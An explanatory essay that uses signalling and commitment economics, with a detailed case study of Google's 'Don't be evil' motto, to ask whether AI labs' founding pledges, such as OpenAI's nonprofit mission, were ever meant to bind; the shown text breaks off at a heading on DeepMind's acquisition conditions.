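# Whether AI Lab Founding Pledges Were Ever Meant to Bind

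## What it means for a pledge to bind, and how intent can be tested

A founding pledge is a public promise that an artificial intelligence lab makes about its purpose, structure or conduct when it starts work or soon after. Most leading labs have made one. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and promised to do its research for the public benefit. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Labs have since dropped or rewritten many of these promises. OpenAI is now a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. *The Rules Don't Apply* (2026), a review in Reformed Journal, finds OpenAI's mission statement about as hollow as Google's old motto, "Don't be evil".

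Some people who have followed these changes think the founders meant what they promised, and that money, competition and ambition later weakened those promises. Others think the founders made the promises to recruit researchers, attract donors and win trust, and never intended them to constrain anyone. Both groups agree on most of what happened after the founding, but they disagree about what the founders intended at the time, which nobody can observe directly. Economists and legal scholars have, however, spent decades studying when a listener can learn anything about a person from a promise they make.

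### The sceptical claim and the case against it

The journalist Karen Hao began covering OpenAI in 2019 thinking its people were the good guys, according to the publisher of her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Three days in the company's offices gave her doubts. OpenAI professed transparency but was highly secretive. In Spokane Public Radio's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025), she reasoned that a nonprofit working purely for the public has no reason to hide its research, while an organisation with commercial plans does.

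Hao applied the point to OpenAI's founding in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs it, entered the field late, when Google already employed much of the best talent. By Hao's account, he saw that he couldn't compete on capital or on being first, so he chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission to attract recruits and public goodwill.

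Kantrowitz (2024) similarly called OpenAI's openness "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source" in his column *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*. He relied on an internal email from January 2016 in which the company's chief scientist linked sharing research to recruitment.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, filed the lawsuit in Kantrowitz's title. His account only partly supports the sceptics. In the passage of his complaint that TheWrap reprints, he accuses the company of doing the opposite of what a "Founding Agreement" required, which presupposes a real promise. But Hao describes him as feeling that Altman used his name and money to set OpenAI up and gave him nothing in return, which is a donor's version of the sceptics' claim.

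In its strongest form, the claim is that a new lab needs researchers who could earn more elsewhere and donors who could give elsewhere, and a noble promise attracts both while requiring nothing of the founder at first. A founder who expects to need a great deal of capital later has good reason to make the promise but not to make it enforceable, so he words it loosely and keeps the power to change it. When the promise gets in his way, he drops it, as he always intended to.

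If that is right, "erosion" is the wrong word, because a promise that never constrained its maker could not weaken. What outsiders took for decline was only the moment when the founder no longer needed the promise. The distinction also affects what a donor or a government should do next. Shielding good intentions from pressure makes sense if they erode under it, but if the intentions were never there, it makes more sense to disregard any promise that nobody can enforce. The facts about OpenAI do not settle the question by themselves, since the Reformed Journal reviewer reads Hao's own book as a story of erosion, in which a lab that set out to be altruistic eventually yielded to a for-profit structure.

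The founders' defenders also have a strong case. Nonprofit status is a poor cover for a profit motive, because it stops the founders from taking the profits if the venture succeeds. The early recruits were specialists who worked beside the founders every day and were well placed to notice a fraud. It also isn't obvious that Altman needed a moral appeal to hire them. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he remembered the pitch as "just come build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work). The research then came to cost far more than a charity could easily pay for. Breaking a promise after it has become much harder to keep doesn't show that the person was lying when she made it. On this view, the founders meant their promises, which eroded as circumstances changed.

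Altman's recollection is weaker evidence than it looks. He gave it about nine years after the event, during a legal dispute over the founding promises. An ambitious technical goal and a reassuring nonprofit form could also both have attracted the same people.

### Sincere pledges and binding pledges

People who argue about founding pledges often fail to distinguish sincere pledges from binding ones. A pledge is sincere if its maker intended, when making it, to keep it. It is binding if someone other than the maker can enforce it, or if breaking it has serious consequences for the maker. A pledge can be both, either, or neither.

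A pledge can bind or fail to bind whether or not the founder is sincere. A sincere founder can be bound if she places her patents in a charity, intending them to stay there, and a state official can sue if anyone takes them out. She can also be unbound, if she announces that the lab will publish all its research and means it, but gives nobody the power to enforce the promise. An insincere founder can be bound if he accepts donations for public research while planning to move the results into his own firm, and a court stops him. He can also be unbound, like an employer who prints an idealistic motto in a recruiting brochure and expects to ignore it once the staff have signed their contracts.

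Sceptics claim that the pledges were marketing, never meant to bind. Showing that nobody could enforce a pledge does not establish this, because a sincere founder's promise to publish everything was also unenforceable. A founder's good faith, in turn, does not prove that the public had any protection.

The phrase "never meant to bind" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the founders did not intend to keep their word, or that they intended to keep it but would not let anyone else hold them to it. Founders who trust their own judgement over that of courts, investors or future directors could easily take the second position, and they would be sincere by the definition above.

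A pledge is sincere if the person making it intends to keep it, whatever their motive. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because it brings customers back still intends to give correct change. Likewise, a founder who adopts a nonprofit structure because it attracts researchers may intend to keep it for that reason.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitment devices

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that a speaker can make or abandon without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end, a speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, because listeners can verify whatever the speaker discloses.

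*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much cheap talk can convey. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender may send any message, true or false, without penalty. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. The more alike the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn from the message. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything if both sides want exactly the same thing, but talk conveys nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

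A promise can be true even if there is no penalty for making it falsely. A founder who shares a recruit's goals can inform the recruit just by talking. But where their interests differ, for instance over who will own the results if they turn out to be worth billions, such talk can carry only coarse information, on Crawford and Sobel's reasoning. That might be one reason why founding pledges favour broad phrases such as "benefit humanity", though founders who wanted to keep their options open would choose the same phrases.

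A costly signal reveals intent because sending it would cost an insincere person more than they would gain. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling*, where Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2. Education of level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker won't study if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so the threshold must be above 1. A more productive worker will study if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so the threshold must be below 2. With a threshold of 1.5, a less productive worker would net 0.5 by studying and a more productive worker would net 1.25. Either would net 1 by not studying, so only the more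 productive worker studies, and the employer can tell the two apart.

The signal works in the example because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, Spence points out, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A costly gesture by a founder is therefore informative only if a founder who was pretending would have found it costlier or less worthwhile.

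A commitment device changes what its maker will want to do later, by removing or penalising the option of going back, whereas a costly signal reveals an intention that already exists. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will stop at $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is above his $20,000 limit. The bet makes his claim true, and he need only show it to the seller.

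Schelling noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so a commitment is only as firm as the unwillingness of whoever holds it to release the person who made it. He also remarked that corporations' legal "right" to be sued is what allows them to make promises, because nobody lends to a borrower whom no court can reach. Where no court is available, a person can stake a reputation instead, but this requires an audience that can see both the promise and the outcome.

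### Why donors trust a nonprofit

Nonprofit status is the most important commitment device in OpenAI's early history. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard account of why it reassures people. Someone who pays for a service to strangers, such as famine relief abroad or research for the benefit of humanity, cannot easily check what the money bought. The owner of a for-profit provider would be tempted to deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it, so the temptation is weaker and donors can give with more confidence.

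Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned this reasoning into a model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder chooses a legal form, collects payment, and only then chooses a level of quality *q*, which costs *c*(*q*) to produce and which no court can verify. The founder loses *b* for each unit of quality withheld, through damage to reputation or through conscience. In a for-profit firm, the founder keeps every dollar saved as cash and so raises quality until the last unit costs *b*. In a nonprofit, the founder can spend the savings only on perquisites such as better offices and shorter days, and values each dollar of these at a fraction *d*. The founder therefore raises quality until the last unit costs the higher amount *b*/*d*, which is twice *b* if *d* is one half.

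Customers and donors foresee this and pay more, so even a completely selfish founder may choose nonprofit status. OpenAI's legal form alone therefore doesn't show that its founders were altruistic. But the model also weakens the sceptics' case, because in it a selfish founder gains from the structure only by accepting its restrictions. Glaeser and Shleifer add that where outsiders cannot easily see whether a founder cares about quality, nonprofit status may signal that the founder does.

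Two of their conditions bear on AI labs. The commitment has value only if the founder cannot collect the payments, convert to a for-profit company, and keep the gains. They judged American law fairly credible here, since it restricts what a converted firm may do with the money, but they noted some abuses. They also found that nonprofit status becomes less attractive as net revenue grows, because perks are a poor substitute for a very large income.

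Legal scholars have disputed how widely Hansmann's account applies. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts it for donors but not for customers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) argues that information gaps have narrowed since Hansmann wrote, and that most dentists run for-profit practices even though their patients can hardly judge the work. Neither objection weakens the account much for a young research lab, because it has donors and no customers, and its donors know very little about what they are buying.

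### A worked example

Suppose a pledge brings any founder 10 units of benefit in recruits, donations and goodwill. A sincere founder loses 4 units by keeping the pledge, while an opportunist loses 20 because he has more lucrative plans for the lab.

Suppose a founder gains 10 by making a pledge, and keeping it takes 4 from a sincere founder and 20 from an opportunist. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 2, both founders make it. The sincere founder keeps her word and nets 10 − 4 = 6, while the opportunist breaks his and nets 10 − 2 = 8, so an outsider who hears the two promises learns nothing from them. If the penalty is 15, the sincere founder still nets 6, but the opportunist's best result from pledging is 10 − 15 = −5, so he stays silent. An outsider can then infer that a founder who makes the pledge is sincere.

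With the low penalty, the sincere founder could have done better by breaking her pledge too, since 2 is less than 4. She keeps it because she meant it, and the numbers don't include any guilt she would feel about breaking it.

These results depend heavily on the figures. If a court imposes the penalty of 15 only one time in five, the average penalty is 3, and the opportunist can again expect to gain 7 from a pledge he doesn't intend to keep. If the benefit rises from 10 to 18, he gains 3 even after paying the full penalty. And if, years later, keeping the pledge costs the sincere founder 40 instead of 4, she too may decide to pay the 15, and her breach would look just like an opportunist's.

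### The legal forms a pledge can take

The consequences of breaking a pledge depend largely on its legal form. The entries below describe the usual position in the United States, where most of the labs are.

| Form | What it is | Who can enforce it | How the maker can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | A motto or public statement of values | As a rule nobody, though staff can resign and the public can object | Stop using it |
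| Contract | An agreement between particular parties | The other party, in court | Persuade or pay the other party to agree to a release |
| Charter provision | A clause in the legal document that creates the corporation | Directors, members, shareholders or the state, depending on the clause | Amend the document, usually by a vote of those in control |
| Charitable trust | Assets that someone gives for a stated charitable purpose, which the recipient has a legal duty to serve | Chiefly the state attorney general | Obtain the approval of a court or the attorney general |
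| Public benefit corporation | A for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests | Shareholders, and not the public that the purpose is supposed to benefit | Weigh the purpose and decide for the shareholders |

A corporation's charter is a document filed with a state. A lab can also publish a statement of principles titled "Charter", but the title alone gives it no more force than a slogan. Labs often combine these forms, so the same promise may appear in a blog post, a certificate of incorporation and an email to a donor, with different wording and consequences in each.

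### Five tests of intent

Evidence of a founder's intent includes private statements, what the founder gave up to make the pledge, the enforcement rights the founder granted to others, the escape clauses in the wording, and what happened when keeping the pledge first required a sacrifice. Any of these alone can mislead.

Private statements come closest to direct evidence of intent. If a founder tells a colleague at the outset that the lab will drop its promise once it has hired enough people, that settles the question for that founder. Few statements are so plain. Many show only that the founder knew the promise would be useful. In the worked example, the sincere founder and the opportunist both receive the benefit of 10, so a pledge that helps with recruiting may still be sincere. A statement supports the sceptic only if it reveals a plan to depart from the promise, or an understanding of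 it that differs from what the public heard.

The date of the evidence also matters. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, reproduced in Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a small open model, partly to discourage others from releasing similar ones. The email is good evidence of a strategic motive in 2022 but poor evidence of anyone's intentions in 2015. Hao's inference from secrecy has the same limitation, since she observed the secrecy four years after the founding. Much of the private record has also come out through litigation, where each side chooses which documents to publicise.

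A founder who gives up shares, salary or control provides the kind of evidence Spence described, which is persuasive if a pretender would have refused to do the same. It is weaker evidence if the founder is already rich or expects to get back what they gave up. The sacrifice also has to be the founder's own. Bloomberg's interviewer said to Altman that OpenAI had often hired top researchers despite having much less money to offer than its competitors, which suggests that the researchers believed in the mission but doesn't show that the founders did.

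Some apparent sacrifices may even benefit the company that makes them. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, citing the danger of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) recounts that some critics asked whether this was a publicity stunt. Schelling had warned that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone makes a visible commitment by calculation, instinct or accident.

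A founder who gives someone else the right to sue, vote or dismiss the management shows a willingness to be constrained. The right is worth less if the founder appoints, pays or can buy off whoever holds it, as with the third party in Schelling's bet. The absence of any such right is weaker evidence of insincerity than sceptics tend to assume, because lawyers advise nearly every client against creating liabilities, and a sincere founder may have followed that advice without a thought. It is stronger evidence if someone proposed an enforcement right and the founder turned it down.

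An escape clause lets the maker of a pledge depart from it without formally breaking it. For example, OpenAI's founding document, quoted in TheWrap, says the corporation will seek to open source its technology "when applicable". Undefined terms can have the same effect. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao points out that nobody agrees on what artificial general intelligence is or what is good for humanity, so a mission that rests on both can be reinterpreted.

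Schelling gives an older example. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. The announcement was not very convincing because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.

Loopholes weaken a commitment, but they don't clearly show bad faith. Careful people include exceptions in promises they intend to keep, because they cannot foresee everything. A founder who expected to break a pledge without consequences would have little need for an exception, so a detailed escape clause may even suggest that its author expected others to hold the lab to the text. The most important considerations are who decides whether the exception applies and whether readers of the pledge knew about it.

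A pledge is first seriously tested when keeping it would require the lab to give up something large. Years of compliance without sacrifice are equally consistent with sincerity and pretence. If the lab keeps the pledge despite a large sacrifice, that is strong evidence that the pledge was sincere or binding, and the enforcement rights may help to show which. Breaking it is weaker evidence that it was neither, because the sacrifice required may have grown beyond anything the founders imagined, or different people may have been in charge by then. The way the pledge is broken can help to distinguish these explanations. Founders who argue over the decision, look for less demanding ways to comply and admit what they are giving up are acting like people who felt some obligation to keep the promise. If they drop it early, when keeping it would take only a modest sacrifice, and there is no recorded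 disagreement, the view that they never meant to be bound becomes much harder to reject.

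## Google's "Don't be evil"

Google adopted its motto about fifteen years before OpenAI opened. Several founders of AI labs, including OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had previously worked there. The motto was a slogan, so nobody outside Google had any evident right to enforce it. But it has a longer history than any AI lab's pledge, and on several occasions keeping it would have meant giving up revenue, a market or a customer.

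### From a staff meeting to a share prospectus

Paul Buchheit, Google's 23rd employee and later the creator of Gmail, suggested the phrase at a meeting on company values in 2000, as Livingston (2007) records in *Paul Buchheit*, a chapter of *Founders at Work*. Douglas Edwards, whom Google hired in 1999 to manage its brand, told Marketplace (2011) that about a dozen other employees attended. He said Buchheit thought like a programmer and saw no need for 10 or 12 explicit rules if one would cover everything. In WNYC Studios' *Confessions of a Google Employee*, Edwards added that the phrase began as an internal guideline for how staff dealt with one another, and that it "slipped out".

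Some accounts also credit Amit Patel, another early employee. WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* cites Randall Stross's book *Planet Google* (2008) as saying that the phrase was on every whiteboard in the company's early years. Stross gives Google's formal version as "You can make money without doing evil", a weaker statement.

This origin counts against the idea that the motto began as marketing. Edwards worked on the brand and was a likely person to invent a marketing slogan, yet he credits an engineer at an internal meeting. However, he was recalling events from a decade earlier, and a phrase meant for staff can still help to recruit more of them. By the time Google sold shares to the public, though, its founders knew that the phrase had a public audience. McHugh's *Google vs. Evil* (2003), published in Wired that January, had credited the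 company's success partly to the rule and said that big business requires moral compromise.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, put the motto in their share prospectus. In the 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Page wrote that doing good for the world would serve shareholders better in the long term, "even if we forgo some short term gains". He was promising to give up short-term profit, but he did not say what the founders would do if something harmful looked likely to stay profitable for decades.

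In the same passage, Google promised not to accept payment for its search results or for inclusion in them, and to label advertisements clearly. An outsider could check these promises. In 2012 the company began charging merchants for inclusion in its shopping search, which had been free. It labelled those listings as sponsored and still did not charge for ordinary web results, so whether it broke the promise depends on whether "search results" includes shopping listings.

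The prospectus also described two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public could buy, had one vote each, and Class B shares, which many existing holders owned, had ten. Page wrote that he, Brin and Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, would control 37.6% of the votes after the sale, and that executives and directors as a group would control 61.4%. Class B shares generally became Class A shares when sold, so the founders' voting power would grow as other early holders sold.

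Page presented this arrangement as a safeguard for the public. He wrote that Google had a responsibility to the world and that the dual-class structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met". The structure did protect the founders from investors who might have objected to their forgoing profit, but also from any who might have objected to their abandoning the motto. Fortune (2014) summarised the arrangement as letting shareholders buy into the company without having a voice in it. When the letter came out, Battelle Media's *Now That The Other Shoe Has Dropped* (2004) noted how often it described an investment in Google as a bet on the two founders.

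Page and Brin kept control of Google, unlike some founders of later AI labs, who gave up control of their companies. They may have meant to keep their word but wanted to be the only judges of whether they had. Ordinary commercial ambition would explain their choice equally well, so the choice is poor evidence about their sincerity.

### What the people behind it said it was for

Buchheit has said that he suggested the phrase because it would be hard to remove once adopted, and partly as a jab at competitors he thought were exploiting their users. The first reason resembles a commitment device, because he hoped it would be embarrassing for the company to drop the phrase later. But he was an employee without control of the company, so his intention doesn't show what the founders intended.

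Schmidt, who joined Google in 2001 and ran it until 2011, told the story differently. Neowin's *Eric Schmidt* quotes him telling the American broadcaster NPR that Page and Brin had invented the motto, and that when he arrived he thought it was "the stupidest rule ever", since there was no book about evil except perhaps the Bible. TechRadar's *Google's Schmidt thought 'don't be evil' was a stupid rule* points out that he was a guest on a comic quiz show, so his choice of words deserves little weight.

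Schmidt did, however, tell much the same story elsewhere. At a talk in London, which Cook reported in *Google's Eric Schmidt Explains How To Use The 'Don't Be Evil' Rule*, he said he had thought the motto was a joke until a meeting about advertising a few months into the job. The group had just agreed on a decision when an engineer pounded the table and called it evil. Schmidt said a long argument followed and Google dropped the idea. He and Jonathan Rosenberg retold the episode in their 2014 book *How Google Works*, dating it to 2001. In a passage reprinted in Quartz's *What Google really means by "Don't be evil"*, they wrote that the motto expressed a value employees deeply felt, but that it was "mainly another way to empower employees".

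If the story is accurate, an engineer used the motto to block a source of revenue when Google was still small. He could halt a decision his seniors had already made without showing that it broke any particular rule. The evidence comes mainly from an executive who enjoyed telling the story, and nobody has said how much money the product would have made.

Schmidt also told Wired in 2003 that evil was whatever Brin said it was, and the introduction to the founders' 2004 Playboy interview repeats the line. Quartz concluded that the word meant whatever Google thought it meant. The motto therefore contained a very wide escape clause, because "evil" was undefined and the person who had made the promise decided how to apply it.

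Schmidt believed that users would hold Google to its pledge. As Mehta (2009) reported in *Eric Schmidt's hypothetical "evil room"*, he argued that if executives announced an evil strategy, "we would be destroyed", because most people could move to a competitor with one click. That threat would bind Google quite firmly, but only if users noticed the misconduct and had somewhere else to go. In August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default, which suggests that leaving was harder than Schmidt had claimed.

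Los Angeles Times' *FriendFeed* (2008) quoted an essay that makes a related argument. A small company has to charm its customers, while a large one can mistreat them without consequence until conditions change. The motto might therefore keep Google from growing lazy, even if its managers found it constraining. On both accounts, good behaviour is also good for long-term profit. China was the first large case in which many people inside and outside the company thought the two conflicted.

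### Censored search in China

Before 2006 Google served Chinese users from computers abroad, and the government's filters often made the service slow or unavailable. In January 2006 the company opened google.cn, which operated inside China and left out results that the authorities banned. Google tried to limit the harm by telling users when it had removed results and by keeping Gmail and its blogging service off Chinese servers, so that it would not have to hand over personal data. Schmidt defended the decision in the motto's terms, saying that the company had drawn up an "evil scale" and found it worse not to serve Chinese users at all.

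Brin voiced doubts within months, telling reporters in June 2006 that Google had compromised its principles in the hope of giving Chinese users more information, and that refusing to censor might make more sense. In 2007 New York City's pension funds proposed a shareholder resolution asking the company to adopt policies against censorship. The board opposed it, and it had almost no chance of passing because insiders' shares carried ten votes each. Brin abstained on a similar proposal the following year, but google.cn kept filtering its results.

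In January 2010, David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, announced that the company was no longer willing to censor google.cn and that this might mean closing the site. Google had discovered that attackers in China had broken into its systems and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. In March the company redirected the site's users to an uncensored service in Hong Kong.

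Google then had about a third of the Chinese search market. Analysts estimated its annual revenue there at a few hundred million dollars, against some $24 billion worldwide in 2009. Google therefore gave up little immediate revenue but much more potential revenue, since China already had more internet users than any other country.

It is hard to tell how much the motto influenced the decision, because the attack gave Google independent reasons to distrust its position in China. Press accounts at the time said Brin pushed to withdraw and Schmidt argued for staying. Brin also had personal reasons, since he had left Moscow at six with his family, who had faced discrimination as Jews, according to Playboy. The share structure gave him and Page enough votes that no investor could overrule them, as the 2004 letter had said it would. The withdrawal is fairly strong evidence that at least one founder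 took the principle seriously. It is weaker evidence of the motto's influence, because Schmidt had used the motto to justify entering China.

Buchheit could not settle the question either. In *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned from Investing in 200+ Startups*, Kuria (2017) asked him about Google's mistakes. He named the entry into China but called it a difficult trade-off and asked, "Which is the greater evil?", because Google's eventual exit left people there without the service.

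The 2010 withdrawal did not become a fixed rule either. In August 2018 journalists revealed that Google was developing a censored search app for China called Dragonfly, which most of its staff had not known about. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Page and Brin, who had made the 2010 decision, held a majority of the votes throughout and could have prevented its reversal, but they let the work begin.

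### The revolt over Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google signed on that year, and most of its employees learned of the contract in early 2018. Around 4,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They wrote that Google should not be in the business of war, named "Don't Be Evil" among the things that set the company apart, and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. *Google quietly removes 'don't be evil' preface from code of conduct* (Cuthbertson, 2018) mentions the resignations and calls Maven an "autonomous weapons project" in its subheading. Google described its own work more narrowly, as software that flagged images for people to review.

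Some managers had foreseen the trouble. In a September 2017 email that later leaked, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI in Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they publicised the contract, because the press would seize on it. She was concerned there with how the work would look. This suggests that Google's reputation for good conduct had made a military contract riskier for the company, but not risky enough to stop it from signing one.

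On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Executives had put its value at $9 million, but according to projections in other leaked emails, the work could grow to as much as $250 million a year. Even the higher figure was small for a company with revenue above $100 billion. The decision hurt Google more by straining relations with a customer that was about to award far bigger contracts.

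The motto had more effect here than it had in China. It gave thousands of people a shared standard that management had published, so they could accuse executives of inconsistency without first having to win an argument about the ethics of war. But it was effective because the people citing it were expensive to replace. A dozen resignations and the prospect of more put pressure on management that the motto alone could not.

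### The AI Principles and their revision

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, less than a week after the Maven announcement. They set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, followed by four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, though Google could proceed where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
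- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

This was far more definite than the motto, because an outsider could at least ask whether a given product was a weapon. DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, had already asked for a ban on military use of its own technology. Pichai called the principles concrete standards that would govern research and affect business decisions, but he also left Google some discretion. The company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and it would be willing to adapt its approach as it learned. It alone would decide what counted as a "principal purpose".

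The first case with a lot of money at stake came within months, in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and also that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The second reason makes it hard to tell how much Google sacrificed, because it may have expected to lose the contract anyway. In December 2022 Google won a share of the successor programme, worth up to $9 billion across four companies.

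On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had grown from a specialised research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that countries were competing to lead it in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security". In the new text, Google still referred to international law and human rights. It promised human oversight and said it would weigh benefits against foreseeable risks, but it did not exclude any category of product in advance.

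None of these reasons shows that the exclusions were insincere in 2018. Competition over military AI had since intensified, and the largest contracts had become more valuable. But Google's managers wrote the list in 2018 to end a staff revolt, and the company revised it when staff had much less leverage. Google had fired dozens of workers in April 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google may have made the promise in good faith and later found it too costly, or executives may have meant to keep it only as long as employees could make trouble. No internal document made public so far shows which explanation is correct.

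### Whether Google deleted the motto in 2018

Google removed "Don't be evil" from the preface of its code of conduct in 2018, but the closing line still told employees not to be evil and to speak up if they saw something they thought wasn't right. News outlets often report, incorrectly, that Google deleted the phrase from the code. An early version of the code opens by calling the phrase "our informal corporate motto" and describes Google's staff as the document's most important audience. According to Android Authority, archived copies show that the phrase was still in the preface on 21 April 2018 and had gone by 4 May, although the page gave 5 April as the date of its last update.

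Search Engine Journal counted the word "evil" four times in the older version of Google's code of conduct and once in the new one, in the closing line. The version that Google dated 17 January 2024 ends with the same line. Google never fully removed the phrase "don't be evil", though WHYY found it in a September 2020 version and wondered when Google had restored it.

Part of the confusion may come from Alphabet, the parent company that Google created in 2015. Roberts (2015) noticed that Alphabet's separate code omitted the motto and told employees to "do the right thing" instead. The 2018 edit also coincided with the Maven protests, so it looked like a confession, though no evidence has emerged connecting the two. Google did move the motto from the first words of its code to the last, and three former employees later based a lawsuit on the wording that remained.

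### The motto as a contract

In November 2019 Google fired four engineers who had been organising colleagues against some of its projects. Three of them, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, had circulated a petition asking the company to promise not to work with US Customs and Border Protection. Google said the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies. ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don't be evil' code* reported that the four denied leaking confidential documents, and that Rivers, Waldman and Duke said the information they had consulted was available to every employee.

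Two years later the three sued in a California state court, alleging that Google had broken their employment contracts, according to Reuters' *Google failed to honor 'don't be evil' pledge in firing engineers* (2021). They argued that the motto was a term of those contracts because it was part of the conduct rules each had signed on joining. The rules told employees to speak up about wrongdoing and warned that they could lose their jobs for not following the code. The three said they had met this obligation by objecting to the border agency's work, and that Google had fired them for doing so. International Business Times' *Here's why these former employees are suing Google* quotes the complaint's name for the obligation, the "'Don't be evil' contractual obligation".

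Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, answered the objection that the motto was too vague. She told WHYY that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms, and that a phrase that can get an employee dismissed "must have meaning". California courts have sometimes treated an employer's personnel policies as implied terms of employment, so the theory had some legal basis. But California law also presumes that an employer may dismiss staff without giving a reason, and jurors would have had to agree that a contract with a government agency was evil, or at least that the engineers could reasonably think so. Rivers's case was harder because she joined in February 2019, when the motto remained only in the closing line of the code of conduct.

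The engineers were also pursuing a complaint through the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. In May 2021 the board wrote that Google had "arguably violated" labour law by dismissing them. The board can order an employer to reinstate workers with back pay but cannot award punitive damages (Fortune, 2021), which helps explain why a contract claim for damages was attractive.

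No court ruled on the theory. The parties settled in March 2022 on secret terms. Google said the settlement covered the labour board charges "and associated litigation", according to Silicon UK. The Verge Today, citing The New York Times, reported that the plaintiffs dropped the motto suit as part of the deal. The settlement may reflect the strength of the labour complaint more than that of the contract claim, and it set no precedent that other employees could cite.

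Even a victory for the engineers would have had a narrow effect. They asked for compensation for losing their jobs, and a judgment in their favor would have protected employees who object to what they consider evil. It would not have stopped Google from working with the border agency, or given any right to sue to the migrants on whose behalf the engineers had protested.

### A standard without an enforcer

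A slogan can still expose a company to more criticism when it behaves badly. In *Why Googlers should read Anil Dash's post*, Google engineer Matt Cutts described how campaigners asked Google to encrypt more of its services because people expected more of the company, even though Gmail already offered more encryption than other large email providers. Cutts found such criticism frustrating but thought it helped to keep Google on track. Outsiders also judged Google by its motto, as in Open to Debate's public debate, *Google violates its "don't be evil" motto*.

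This kind of pressure worked best when the people applying it could also withhold something Google needed. In 2001 an engineer in a small meeting could withhold agreement, and in 2018 thousands of specialists could withhold their labour. It worked badly for outside shareholders, who had too few votes, and for the four organisers in 2019, whom the company could do without.

Buchheit and many employees plainly meant the motto sincerely, and Brin's part in the withdrawal from China suggests that he did too. But the founders kept the power to interpret it and gave no one else a way to enforce it. This supports the claim that they never meant the motto to bind them, in the sense of letting others hold them to it, though it does not show that they planned to break it.

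A provision in Google's corporate charter would have been harder to abandon, because changing it would have required a board decision, a shareholder vote and a public filing. But executives and directors held 61.4% of the votes after the 2004 share sale and could probably have passed the change themselves. Nonprofit status would have changed much more, because Page and Brin would have had to forgo the profits and answer to a state attorney general. Google only had to edit a web page to move the motto out of the preface in 2018, and reporters found out weeks later by comparing archived copies.

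## The conditions DeepMind set when Google bought it

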